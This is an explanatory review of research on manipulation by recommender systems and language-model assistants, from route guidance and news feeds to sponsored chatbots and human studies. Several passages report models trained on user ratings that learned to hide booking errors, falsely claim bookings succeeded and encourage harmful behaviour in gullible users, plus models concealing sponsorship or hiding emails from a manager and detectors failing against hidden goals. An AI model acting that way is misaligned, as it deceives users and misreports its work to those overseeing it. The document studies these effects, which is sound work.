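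Evacuations leave no time to collect 200 days of records, so a planner has to learn about travellers while directing them. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*. Each traveller takes either the recommended route or a usual one to the same destination. The chance of complying depends on how the two routes compare in travel time, how familiar and congested the recommended route is, and how well recent advice has worked. The planner doesn't know how much weight travellers give to each factor.

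With the weights used in the simulations, a traveller advised to take an uncongested, half-familiar route that is as fast as the usual one does so 72% of the time if the planner's recent record scores 0.6 out of 1, and 59% of the time if it scores zero. Guo and colleagues describe credibility as a resource that the planner builds up or uses up with every recommendation.

The simulation covered part of the highway network of eastern Massachusetts, with four groups of travellers, three routes for each and a three-hour horizon. All the usual routes shared one road prone to incidents. The planner's cost combined travel time with a penalty for travellers who hadn't arrived by the end. Updating the planner's beliefs during the operation cut this cost by 2.8% to 3.3%, depending on its initial beliefs. That reduction is the combined effect of learning about travellers, road conditions and the planner's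 own record. Planning ahead mattered more than knowing about the travellers, since a short-sighted planner given the true weights still had costs about 5% higher than a far-sighted one that had to learn them.

The planner learns about compliance only when it recommends something other than a traveller's usual route. If the advice matches the habit, the traveller takes that route whether or not they trust the planner. A recommender that only confirmed people's habits would have perfect compliance but no evidence of how far people trusted it. Guo and colleagues' planner always keeps some share of travellers on every route, so it keeps learning. As with hidden exploration, some people receive advice that is useful partly because of what their response reveals, although here the designers didn't choose it for that purpose.

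Brown, Nadendla and Das (2025), in *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation*, estimate the trust of a single driver, who can turn down as many as three suggestions per trip. The driver's expected time for a route is

trust × (the system's estimate) + (1 − trust) × (the driver's own estimate).

Suppose the system estimates that a route takes 12 minutes, but the driver believes it takes 20. After seeing the estimate, a driver with a trust level of 0.25 expects 18 minutes, and one with a trust level of 0.5 expects 16. If the alternatives average 17, only the more trusting driver accepts the route. The system can't observe the trust level directly, so it starts with a guess of 0.5 and corrects it after each response. In simulations on a map of Sioux Falls, the error in this guess sometimes grew at first but began to converge to zero after about forty interactions.

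Forty trips is about a month of commuting both ways, short enough to be practical for a navigation app. The test conditions were favourable, because the system had accurate traffic information and its model of the driver had the right form. Brown and colleagues also plan to study when dishonesty would help reduce congestion. An accurate estimate of trust would be useful for that too, since it indicates how large an exaggeration a driver will act on.

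A recommender can also offer a choice instead of relying on refusals. The recommender in *Preference-Centric Route Recommendation* (Yang, Pan and Zhu, 2025) suggests two routes at a time and learns from which one the user picks. Its regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), a slower rate of learning than the usual √T, because it sometimes has to give users poor routes to make the comparison informative.

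### How trust responds to false advice

*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) simulates false route guidance. For 50 days, an attacker makes routes through ten important roads look faster than they are. Drivers combine the guidance with their own experience and weight the guidance according to how much they trust it. A day counts against the guidance if its average error is more than six minutes. One bad day counts as much as five good ones, and older days gradually count less.

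| Times understated by | Extra total travel time if trust never changes | Extra total travel time if trust adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

When simulated drivers can lose trust in the guidance, understating travel times by 30% does more damage than understating them by 70%. The 30% understatement produces an average error of under three minutes on the first day, which drivers tolerate, so they keep following the guidance for all 50 days. The 70% understatement destroys their trust, and they go back to relying on experience. Even so, the largest understatement raised total travel time by as much as 54% before trust collapsed.

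After the largest lie ended, traffic recovered at once, but drivers' trust took about 77 days to return. During that time drivers discounted accurate guidance, which would matter if an accident meant they urgently needed good advice. Ka and Ukkusuri therefore recommend that operators monitor compliance as well as delays.

The false guidance here comes from an attacker, but a recommender that skewed its own estimates would have the same effect in this model. If drivers follow slightly false advice, it counts as aligned, so it isn't manipulation under the narrow definition, though it would be under a definition based on deception. Learning from experience protects users much less against recommenders that lie a little than against those that lie a lot.

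Drivers in the models of Bang, Guo, Brown, Ka and their colleagues may distrust a suggestion enough to ignore it, but none learns to take B because the recommender suggested A. The simulations therefore leave out contrarian drivers for whom every suggestion is misaligned. A recommender that estimated trust on a scale from zero to one could mistake such a driver for someone who pays no attention.

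### A news feed that changes its audience

Simulations of content feeds had already raised the worry about manipulation between 2020 and 2022, using much simpler recommenders than those now in use. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They wanted to know when a system would do the second, even though nobody had designed it to plan ahead.

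The simulated news feed has several types of user and several types of article. At each step one user visits, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article. Seeing an article at the top increases interest in its topic among all users of that type. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the current click.

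Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune such systems, and trained 20 copies of the recommender at once. After every ten steps, the method replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusted their settings. No individual copy was trained to plan beyond the current click, but the method was more likely to keep a copy whose audience had become predictable.

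Over 20 trials with matched random seeds, this tuning made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and increased the overall change in interests. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed their users less with the tuning than without it, which suggests that a recommender must be fairly accurate before it can exploit this incentive.

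Part of this effect doesn't fit the usual definitions of manipulation. A reader who gives up on a dull feed has not been deceived, and their preferences may not have changed. But the recommender's score rises because that reader left, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement.

In a smaller experiment that shows the mechanism more clearly, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a learner that counts only the current reward (γ = 0) should never cooperate. Learners without the extra tuning almost never did, but those with it often cooperated.

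Even plain Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed this test, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner usually repeated its last choice, its rating of "cooperate" came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0, and its rating of "defect" mostly from steps that followed defection, where the reward is −0.5. The learner thus credited its current choice with a reward that came from its previous choice. A system can therefore learn to act as if future rewards counted even when its objective excludes them.

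Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that each inherits the results of another's behaviour. This reduced cooperation almost to normal in the small tests, except in some runs with few learners and very frequent tuning. It didn't work well in the news feed simulation.

### Polarisation, trusted regions and irrationality

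The Q-learning recommender that polarised Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated users was meant to plan ahead, unlike Krueger and colleagues' recommender. It received reward for engagement over time, so it used early suggestions of political content to polarise users and later showed them content that matched the views it had produced.

Suppose, for illustration, that a moderate reader clicks on half of all stories and a polarised one clicks on 80% of the stories from their own side. If polarising the reader takes three provocative stories that each get a click only 20% of the time, the recommender loses 0.9 expected clicks. It then gains 0.3 expected clicks on each later story, so polarising the reader increases expected total clicks in any run of more than six stories. A recommender can find this policy without any concept of polarisation, given enough trials in which some readers happened to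 polarise.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect such a policy before deployment. They trained a model on records of how users responded to earlier recommenders to predict how people's preferences would shift under a new one. The designer defines a trusted region of acceptable shifts, such as those that would have occurred without the system's interference, and training penalizes the recommender for causing shifts outside it. In simulations, the model predicted how users would respond to new recommenders, and recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement.

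A new recommender may lead users into situations that the old records don't cover, where the model's predictions are least reliable. The method also requires someone to choose the trusted region, and a narrow one can leave the system little room to be useful. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, but the designer then has to decide how much influence to accept in exchange for a click. Two related approaches build safeguards into the objective: path-specific objectives, also from 2022, and Mariano and Frasca's 2026 penalty on departures from a baseline.

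A recommender's danger depends on what it knows about its users as well as what it optimises. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) compare model recommenders that know different things about a user. They conclude that knowing people's irrationalities makes a system more dangerous than knowing their values does, however powerful the system is.

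A hypothetical example shows the reason. Suppose every article has a value to the reader and an irrational pull, such as that of a teasing headline, and both vary independently between 0 and 1. The reader clicks with a probability equal to the average of the two. A recommender given only the values picks an article with a value close to 1, and its pull is 0.5 on average. A recommender given only the pulls picks an article with a pull close to 1, and its value is 0.5 on average. Both get clicks about 75% of the time, but the second recommender's picks are, on average, no more valuable to the reader than random articles.

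Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that systems learn values directly, rather than first learning people's biases and then inferring their values from their behaviour. This is hard for a service whose main evidence is clicks. In the example, a click is equally strong evidence of value and of pull, so the service would need another source of evidence, such as asking readers later whether an article was worth their time.

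### What simulated users can show

With simulated users, researchers can read a driver's beliefs directly, compare a reader's interests before and after recommendations, and rerun the same population with a different recommender, which they can't do with real people. A single run can also refute a general claim, even if the simulated users don't resemble real ones. Krueger and colleagues' small test shows that a learner with γ = 0 can still have long-run incentives.

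Simulations are much weaker evidence about how large or common an effect is. Krueger and colleagues note that they built the change in users into their feed, so the experiment shows only that tuning can speed up that change. Their results also depend on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on the audience changing faster than its interests. Ka and Ukkusuri chose their trust settings for illustration instead of measuring them. In a version with a 70% understatement, recovery took 38 days when bad and good days counted equally, and 88 days when a bad day counted 15 times as much as a good one. The figure of 77 days is therefore not a forecast for any city.

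The estimation results are probably optimistic for a related reason. Guo and colleagues' planner has to estimate how strongly travellers react to delay and familiarity, but it starts with the right factors and the right formula for combining them. A planner dealing with real people could have the wrong formula.

The models also differ in how a driver's trust changes with experience. Suppose an app recommends a route that is better for traffic as a whole, and accurately estimates that it will take 25 minutes when the usual route takes 20. In Ka and Ukkusuri's model, the driver's trust goes up because the estimate was accurate. In Guo and colleagues' model, it goes down because the recommended route was more than 5% slower than the usual one. In Bang and colleagues' model, it stays the same because drivers don't learn from experience. Whether a recommender can be honest about advice that leaves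 the user worse off without losing their trust depends on which model is closest to how people behave, which only studies of people can determine.

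## Experiments on language models that make recommendations

The simulated recommenders for roads and news feeds could only pick from a fixed set of signals or articles. A language model that recommends a flight also describes it, asks questions beforehand and omits some information. Researchers have tested language models in this role, mostly with simulated users, for harm, deception or the exploitation of a weakness. Each experiment uses its own standard. None uses the narrow sense of manipulation from the route-advice model, which would rarely apply because the users usually accept the advice.

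### Training a model on its users' approval

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, which makes these ratings attractive as training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied how such training could affect Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time. They call users "gameable" if a model can get good ratings from them by behaving harmfully.

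In the training loop, the model talks to users played by a second language model, which also rates the replies. Training then makes the best-rated kinds of reply more likely and the worst-rated kinds less likely. The updated model talks to more users, and this repeats until the ratings stop rising. Nobody instructs the model to deceive, and Llama had already been through safety training.

In the booking setting, a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned not to mention it. Sometimes it falsely reported that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather in New York.

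In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying their first cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In two other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

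### How few susceptible users are enough

Most people who talk to a chatbot about a drug problem probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

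A model can score higher by treating gameable users differently, even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose gameable users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice scores 0.98 on average and giving everyone encouragement scores 0.02, but a model that gives each group what it rewards scores 1. The model in the experiment could tell the groups apart because each conversation came with background on the user, which for gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

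Such targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, presumably because nothing in those tests resembled a gameable user. The model's written reasoning didn't settle its intent either, because it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and other research has found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

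Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was adding ordinary safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could make the model seem safer than it was. The second was using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped but backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

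These users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users are gameable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in commercial use, provides some evidence about real ratings. The developers found that users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. They used these predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies, not as the reward in reinforcement learning.

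*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found similar effects in models trained to win over customers in simulated markets. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

### Rating advice after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that could see every product's features, but the simulated customer could not. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. For example, if a customer needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 for one when the cheapest costs $800, the purchase scores 0.8.

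When customers rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, although none of the televisions on offer did.

To address this, Liang and colleagues simulate what happens after the purchase and show raters the result before they rate the chatbot. With this change, customers' true scores rose throughout training and ended above zero. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

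Ratings given in hindsight work well for facts that a buyer eventually discovers, such as a screen's resolution. They would not protect Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, because he would give his rating after the system had already changed him.

### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

A model can also give bad advice because the company that deploys it asks it to in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsored airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

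Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Across all models, the rate was 64% for users who seemed well off and 49% for those who seemed poor.

In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models usually brought up the sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. This omission would count as manipulation under a definition based on secrecy, though a test for lies would have missed it.

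The most harmful results came from a third test, in which a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The prompt asked the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of replies.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on twelve models, ten of them with openly available weights. They ran fewer trials, but the main findings held. For GPT-3.5, they also varied the user's wealth and the commission the company would earn from the sponsor. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

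The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because another language model classified the replies. For the same set of replies, the sponsored rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge and 71% with GPT-4o-mini.

### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tested short requests that a user could add to the question about flights. The most effective request was for the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable flight.

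| Request added by the user | Sponsored rate, ten open models | Sponsored rate, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When the company's system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced the rate to zero.

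The table's contribution is less clear, because the same request also tells the model to choose by price, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well. Both requests replace the model's judgment with the user's rule. This protects people who know what they want and can say so, but someone choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment may have no such rule.

In the payday-loan test, the open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues argue that only safety training can help here, and that comparison requests and price-comparison sites would not, because a person in distress is in no position to shop around. But they tested comparison requests only on flights, not loans. A borrower who asked for a table of every option, including a payment plan or help from a charity, might still get better advice.

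### Telling orders from training

The newest experiment on hidden instructions separates the instruction's effect from what the model would recommend anyway. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended when it had no commercial goal. They then instructed the model to get the customer to take the other one. In one case, a customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when instructed to steer the customer to the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

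Fourteen of the models followed such instructions. Across the nine open models, the share of replies pushing the company's option rose from 14% to 54%. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in no more than about 2% of replies under any instruction. Jiang and colleagues define manipulation as a push that results from the company's goal and uses the customer's disclosed vulnerability as a reason or as pressure. To measure it, they compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue. The instruction increased the use of a customer's finances as a reason or as pressure by 10 percentage points more among customers who said money was tight.

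When a model gives bad advice because a company instructed it to in the prompt, deleting the instruction removes the bad advice, and the company that wrote the instruction is responsible. The booking model that hid errors had no such instruction, so its developer would have to retrain it and might not know that anything was wrong. Instructions and training overlap as causes, because developers train models to rank a company's instructions above the user's, which is partly why a sponsor's instruction works.

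Someone who sees only the conversation may not be able to tell the causes apart. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to detect replies that exploited a vulnerability, and these detectors were right 83% of the time when they read both the customer's message and the reply. Detectors could also identify whether a push came from a company's instruction when the instruction was open. But when the company told the recommending model to hide its goal, they scored between 53% and 61% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Including hidden goals in the training data raised the score to 84% on recommending models that the detector had not seen. Jiang and colleagues suggest a simpler solution, in which platforms require companies to register their commercial goals.

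### Influence through the choice of question

A sponsor can also influence a recommendation without changing the step that chooses the product. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model asks a simulated shopper a question, and a separate recommender, which doesn't know who the sponsor is, chooses a product based on the answer.

Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable than their rival, worse on a second feature and equal on battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Two shoppers both truthfully answer comfort, and the recommender picks the sponsored pair for both. This suits the first shopper, who cares most about comfort. The second shopper cares most about the second feature, which the question left out, and values the sponsored pair at 0.525 and the rival at 0.760. Nobody lied, and the recommender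 used the answers sensibly, but the assistant determined the answers by choosing which features to ask about.

Li tested 40 cases with GPT-6-sol asking the questions. Telling the model only that the platform would benefit from one product changed no recommendations. When Li instructed it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not the rival's, the share of recommendations for the sponsored product rose from 40% to 70%. Twelve shoppers ended up worse off and none better off. A language model that checked 20 of these conversations found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. When it checked the questions, it found that they had left out the main trade-off in all 20. Auditors should therefore look at what an assistant asks as well as what it recommends.

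All the products followed one artificial template, and Li invented the shoppers' values. The experiment shows that this channel of influence works, but gives no evidence that shopping assistants use it unprompted.

### Helping people form preferences they do not have yet

Li's shoppers had complete preferences and only needed the right question. Real shoppers often don't. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so can't say how much they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that an assistant should help such users develop preferences. Their model of the user, CoPref, starts with a few preferences and adds others depending on what the assistant does:

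- A question is enough for features such as price, where people already know what they want.
- For some features, such as the style of a neckline, people may need to see examples.
- Technical features, such as the type of fabric, may need an explanation.

In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater, and all of them asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show that these preferences were stable or would have led to a better purchase.

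In CoShop, a benchmark built on this model, an assistant has up to five turns to talk with a simulated user about clothes, films or books. The assistant then recommends five items, and the user picks one using only the preferences they have formed so far. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly.

None of the five language models had a success rate above 56% in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but succeeded in only 28% of CoShop conversations. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what the user had already said. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the assistant's descriptions of items with full catalogue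 entries, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

Teaching can help the user and the system agree while both are learning. The assistant learns what to search for, and the user gets better at judging the results. Simulated users who knew all their preferences and had complete product descriptions chose the target product more often than the assistants ranked it first. An informed user can therefore correct a recommender's mistakes that an uninformed user would accept.

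The same teaching also lets the recommender steer the user. Suppose a hiker would care equally about tread, width and waterproofing after learning about all three. The sponsored boots suit the hiker only on tread, and a rival pair suits the hiker on the other two. An assistant that explains all three features leads the hiker to the rival pair. If it explains only tread, the hiker chooses the sponsored boots, even though everything the assistant says is true and the hiker is happy to follow its advice.

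CoShop can't fully measure this danger. The target matches every preference the user could form, so an assistant that leaves out a feature can make another item look as good as the target but never better. The user's eventual preference is also fixed in advance, so the wording of the assistant's explanation can't change it. But real people's new preferences may depend on which examples they see first.

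Measures of preference shift don't settle whether the recommendation was manipulative either. If the hiker has no view on tread, the assistant has no earlier taste to preserve, and under a no-action baseline the hiker would stay ignorant. A more useful test might be whether the assistant taught the user about the features that best distinguish the available products, including any on which the sponsor's product does badly.

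### Whether manipulation is a stable trait

A model that manipulates less than others in one task may manipulate more in another, which matters to a company choosing a model. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios. They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision. They ranked the models in each of five tasks, including bargaining, debate and sales, under instructions that permitted manipulation. The most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

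This is good evidence against a single manipulation score, but weaker evidence that models have no stable tendencies. With only six models, any one correlation is very uncertain. The tasks also measured different things. The debate score was how far jurors' beliefs moved, which depends on persuasive skill, while the sales score was the share of false or misleading answers to a buyer's questions.

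Other results also suggest that a model's behaviour varies between kinds of task. GPT-4o advertised an unnecessary study service in only 4% of Maier and colleagues' trials, but promoted payday lenders in all of them. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested payday lenders to Wu and colleagues' users, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. Behaviour may be more consistent within one kind of task, since GPT-6.1-sol resisted the company's goal across scenarios from 12 areas of life.

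The triggers for manipulation also vary. In the sales task, the product's quality mattered most, because honest answers about a defective product would lose the sale. In a sixth task, the models sorted a manager's email under a hidden instruction to keep certain topics, such as billing complaints, from reaching the manager. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the number of such emails. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing under any wording, while Llama 3.3 70B hid about a fifth of the relevant messages even when its instructions forbade this.

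Zaman and colleagues also found that describing a reward in the prompt usually had little effect unless the reward changed the task's actual pay-offs. The open models in Jiang and colleagues' study did push harder when the prompt offered 100 points for success, in 69% of replies instead of 54%. But that prompt also told them to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared, which may explain the increase better than the points do.

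## Experiments and field studies with people

Experiments with simulated shoppers can show that a language model will promote a sponsor's product, but they can't show whether real people would buy it, notice the promotion or regret the purchase. Each outcome is relevant to a different definition of manipulation. Studies of social media feeds and everyday chatbot use mostly examine the broader question of whether these systems serve the values people say they hold.

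### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed each person to treat as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

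Some participants used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Three others had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another had instructions to hide its intent.

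| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the researchers explained the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
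| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion score zero.

The effect came from persuasion, since a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first did little better than the search engine. The five models had similar effects and rarely made false claims about sponsored books. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that underselling the alternatives may matter more than praising the sponsor's product.

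### What labels change

The labels and warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but with about 400 people in each group, that result is compatible with both no effect and a fall of about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran in separate experiments two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even a 12-point fall would have left the chatbot far more influential than the search engine.

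Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have registered the label without using it to judge the chatbot's arguments. An advertisement beside a list of search results is easy to discount, but here the same chatbot described both the sponsored book and the alternatives. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues think regulators may have to require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals, or to allow independent audits.

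Labels make it harder to apply a definition of manipulation that requires secrecy. If disclosure is enough to make an influence open, the labelled chatbot did not manipulate anyone, although it changed choices nearly as much as the unlabelled one. Carroll and colleagues instead define covertness by what people notice, and by that definition the influence remained covert for many participants. Their definition seems better for judging the effect on users, but a company can control what it discloses more easily than what its customers notice.

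When the chatbot hid its intent, it persuaded fewer people, partly because it used personal appeals less and described rival books more fully. Its users still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as search engine users did, and only 15% of the chatbot's users reported any bias.

### Whether the buyers were worse off

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, reasoning that those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar.

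On this evidence, the persuasive chatbot did not manipulate its users under a definition that requires harm. But the test could easily have missed a moderate harm. The persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 34% of participants compared with the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first. If those people had become 10 percentage points less likely to keep their book, the overall share who kept their book would have fallen by only 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points for a difference between two groups of this size.

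The timing is also a problem because participants valued the book just after a chatbot had praised it. Their judgment may therefore reflect the influence being tested, as Bob's approval of conspiracy theories did after his conversion. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Some of those who gave up the book may have realised they didn't want it, while others may just have resented the deception.

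Serious harm was unlikely in the experiment because the chatbot found the five books that best matched each request and promoted one of them at random, so a sponsored book was on average as suitable as the other four. Real sponsors may pay to promote products that are worse or more expensive, like the flights at nearly twice the price in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Under a harm-based definition, the same chatbot using the same tactics would therefore manipulate a customer when the sponsored book was a poor match but not when it was a good one. That may be reasonable for deciding whether someone deserves compensation, but it is a poor way to judge the chatbot's conduct, because the chatbot promoted whichever book the software had marked, whether or not it was the best match. Akbulut and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm fits the experiment better. The hidden persuasion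 plausibly caused process harm, and the researchers did not detect outcome harm.

### Predicting how far a conversation moves someone

Shen and colleagues tested whether software can identify which conversations change people's minds, which a regulator focused on effects would need to know. They had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the model used manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden incentive, either harmful or meant to benefit the user. In the other two, it had none. In half of the conditions, the model also received the participant's personal profile.

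Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but this average counts changes in either direction and includes conversations with no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of an effect.

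Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the transcripts. Only one of the scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, tracked how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was only 0.14. As in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, manipulative language was a poor guide to whether people changed their minds.

Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, still had a typical error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Adding the participant's personality and background did not consistently help.

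These predictions are too weak to show whether a particular user has been misled, but they might help an auditor choose which conversations to read. They could also help a manipulator choose between scripts, which is a reason to be cautious about improving them.

### What an engagement-based feed selects

Laboratory conversations last minutes and follow researchers' instructions. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied a working recommender by auditing Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

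Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Its selection was angrier than the chronological list by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to political opponents by 0.24 each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection.

For each tweet, the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so for political tweets, engagement conflicted with what users said they wanted.

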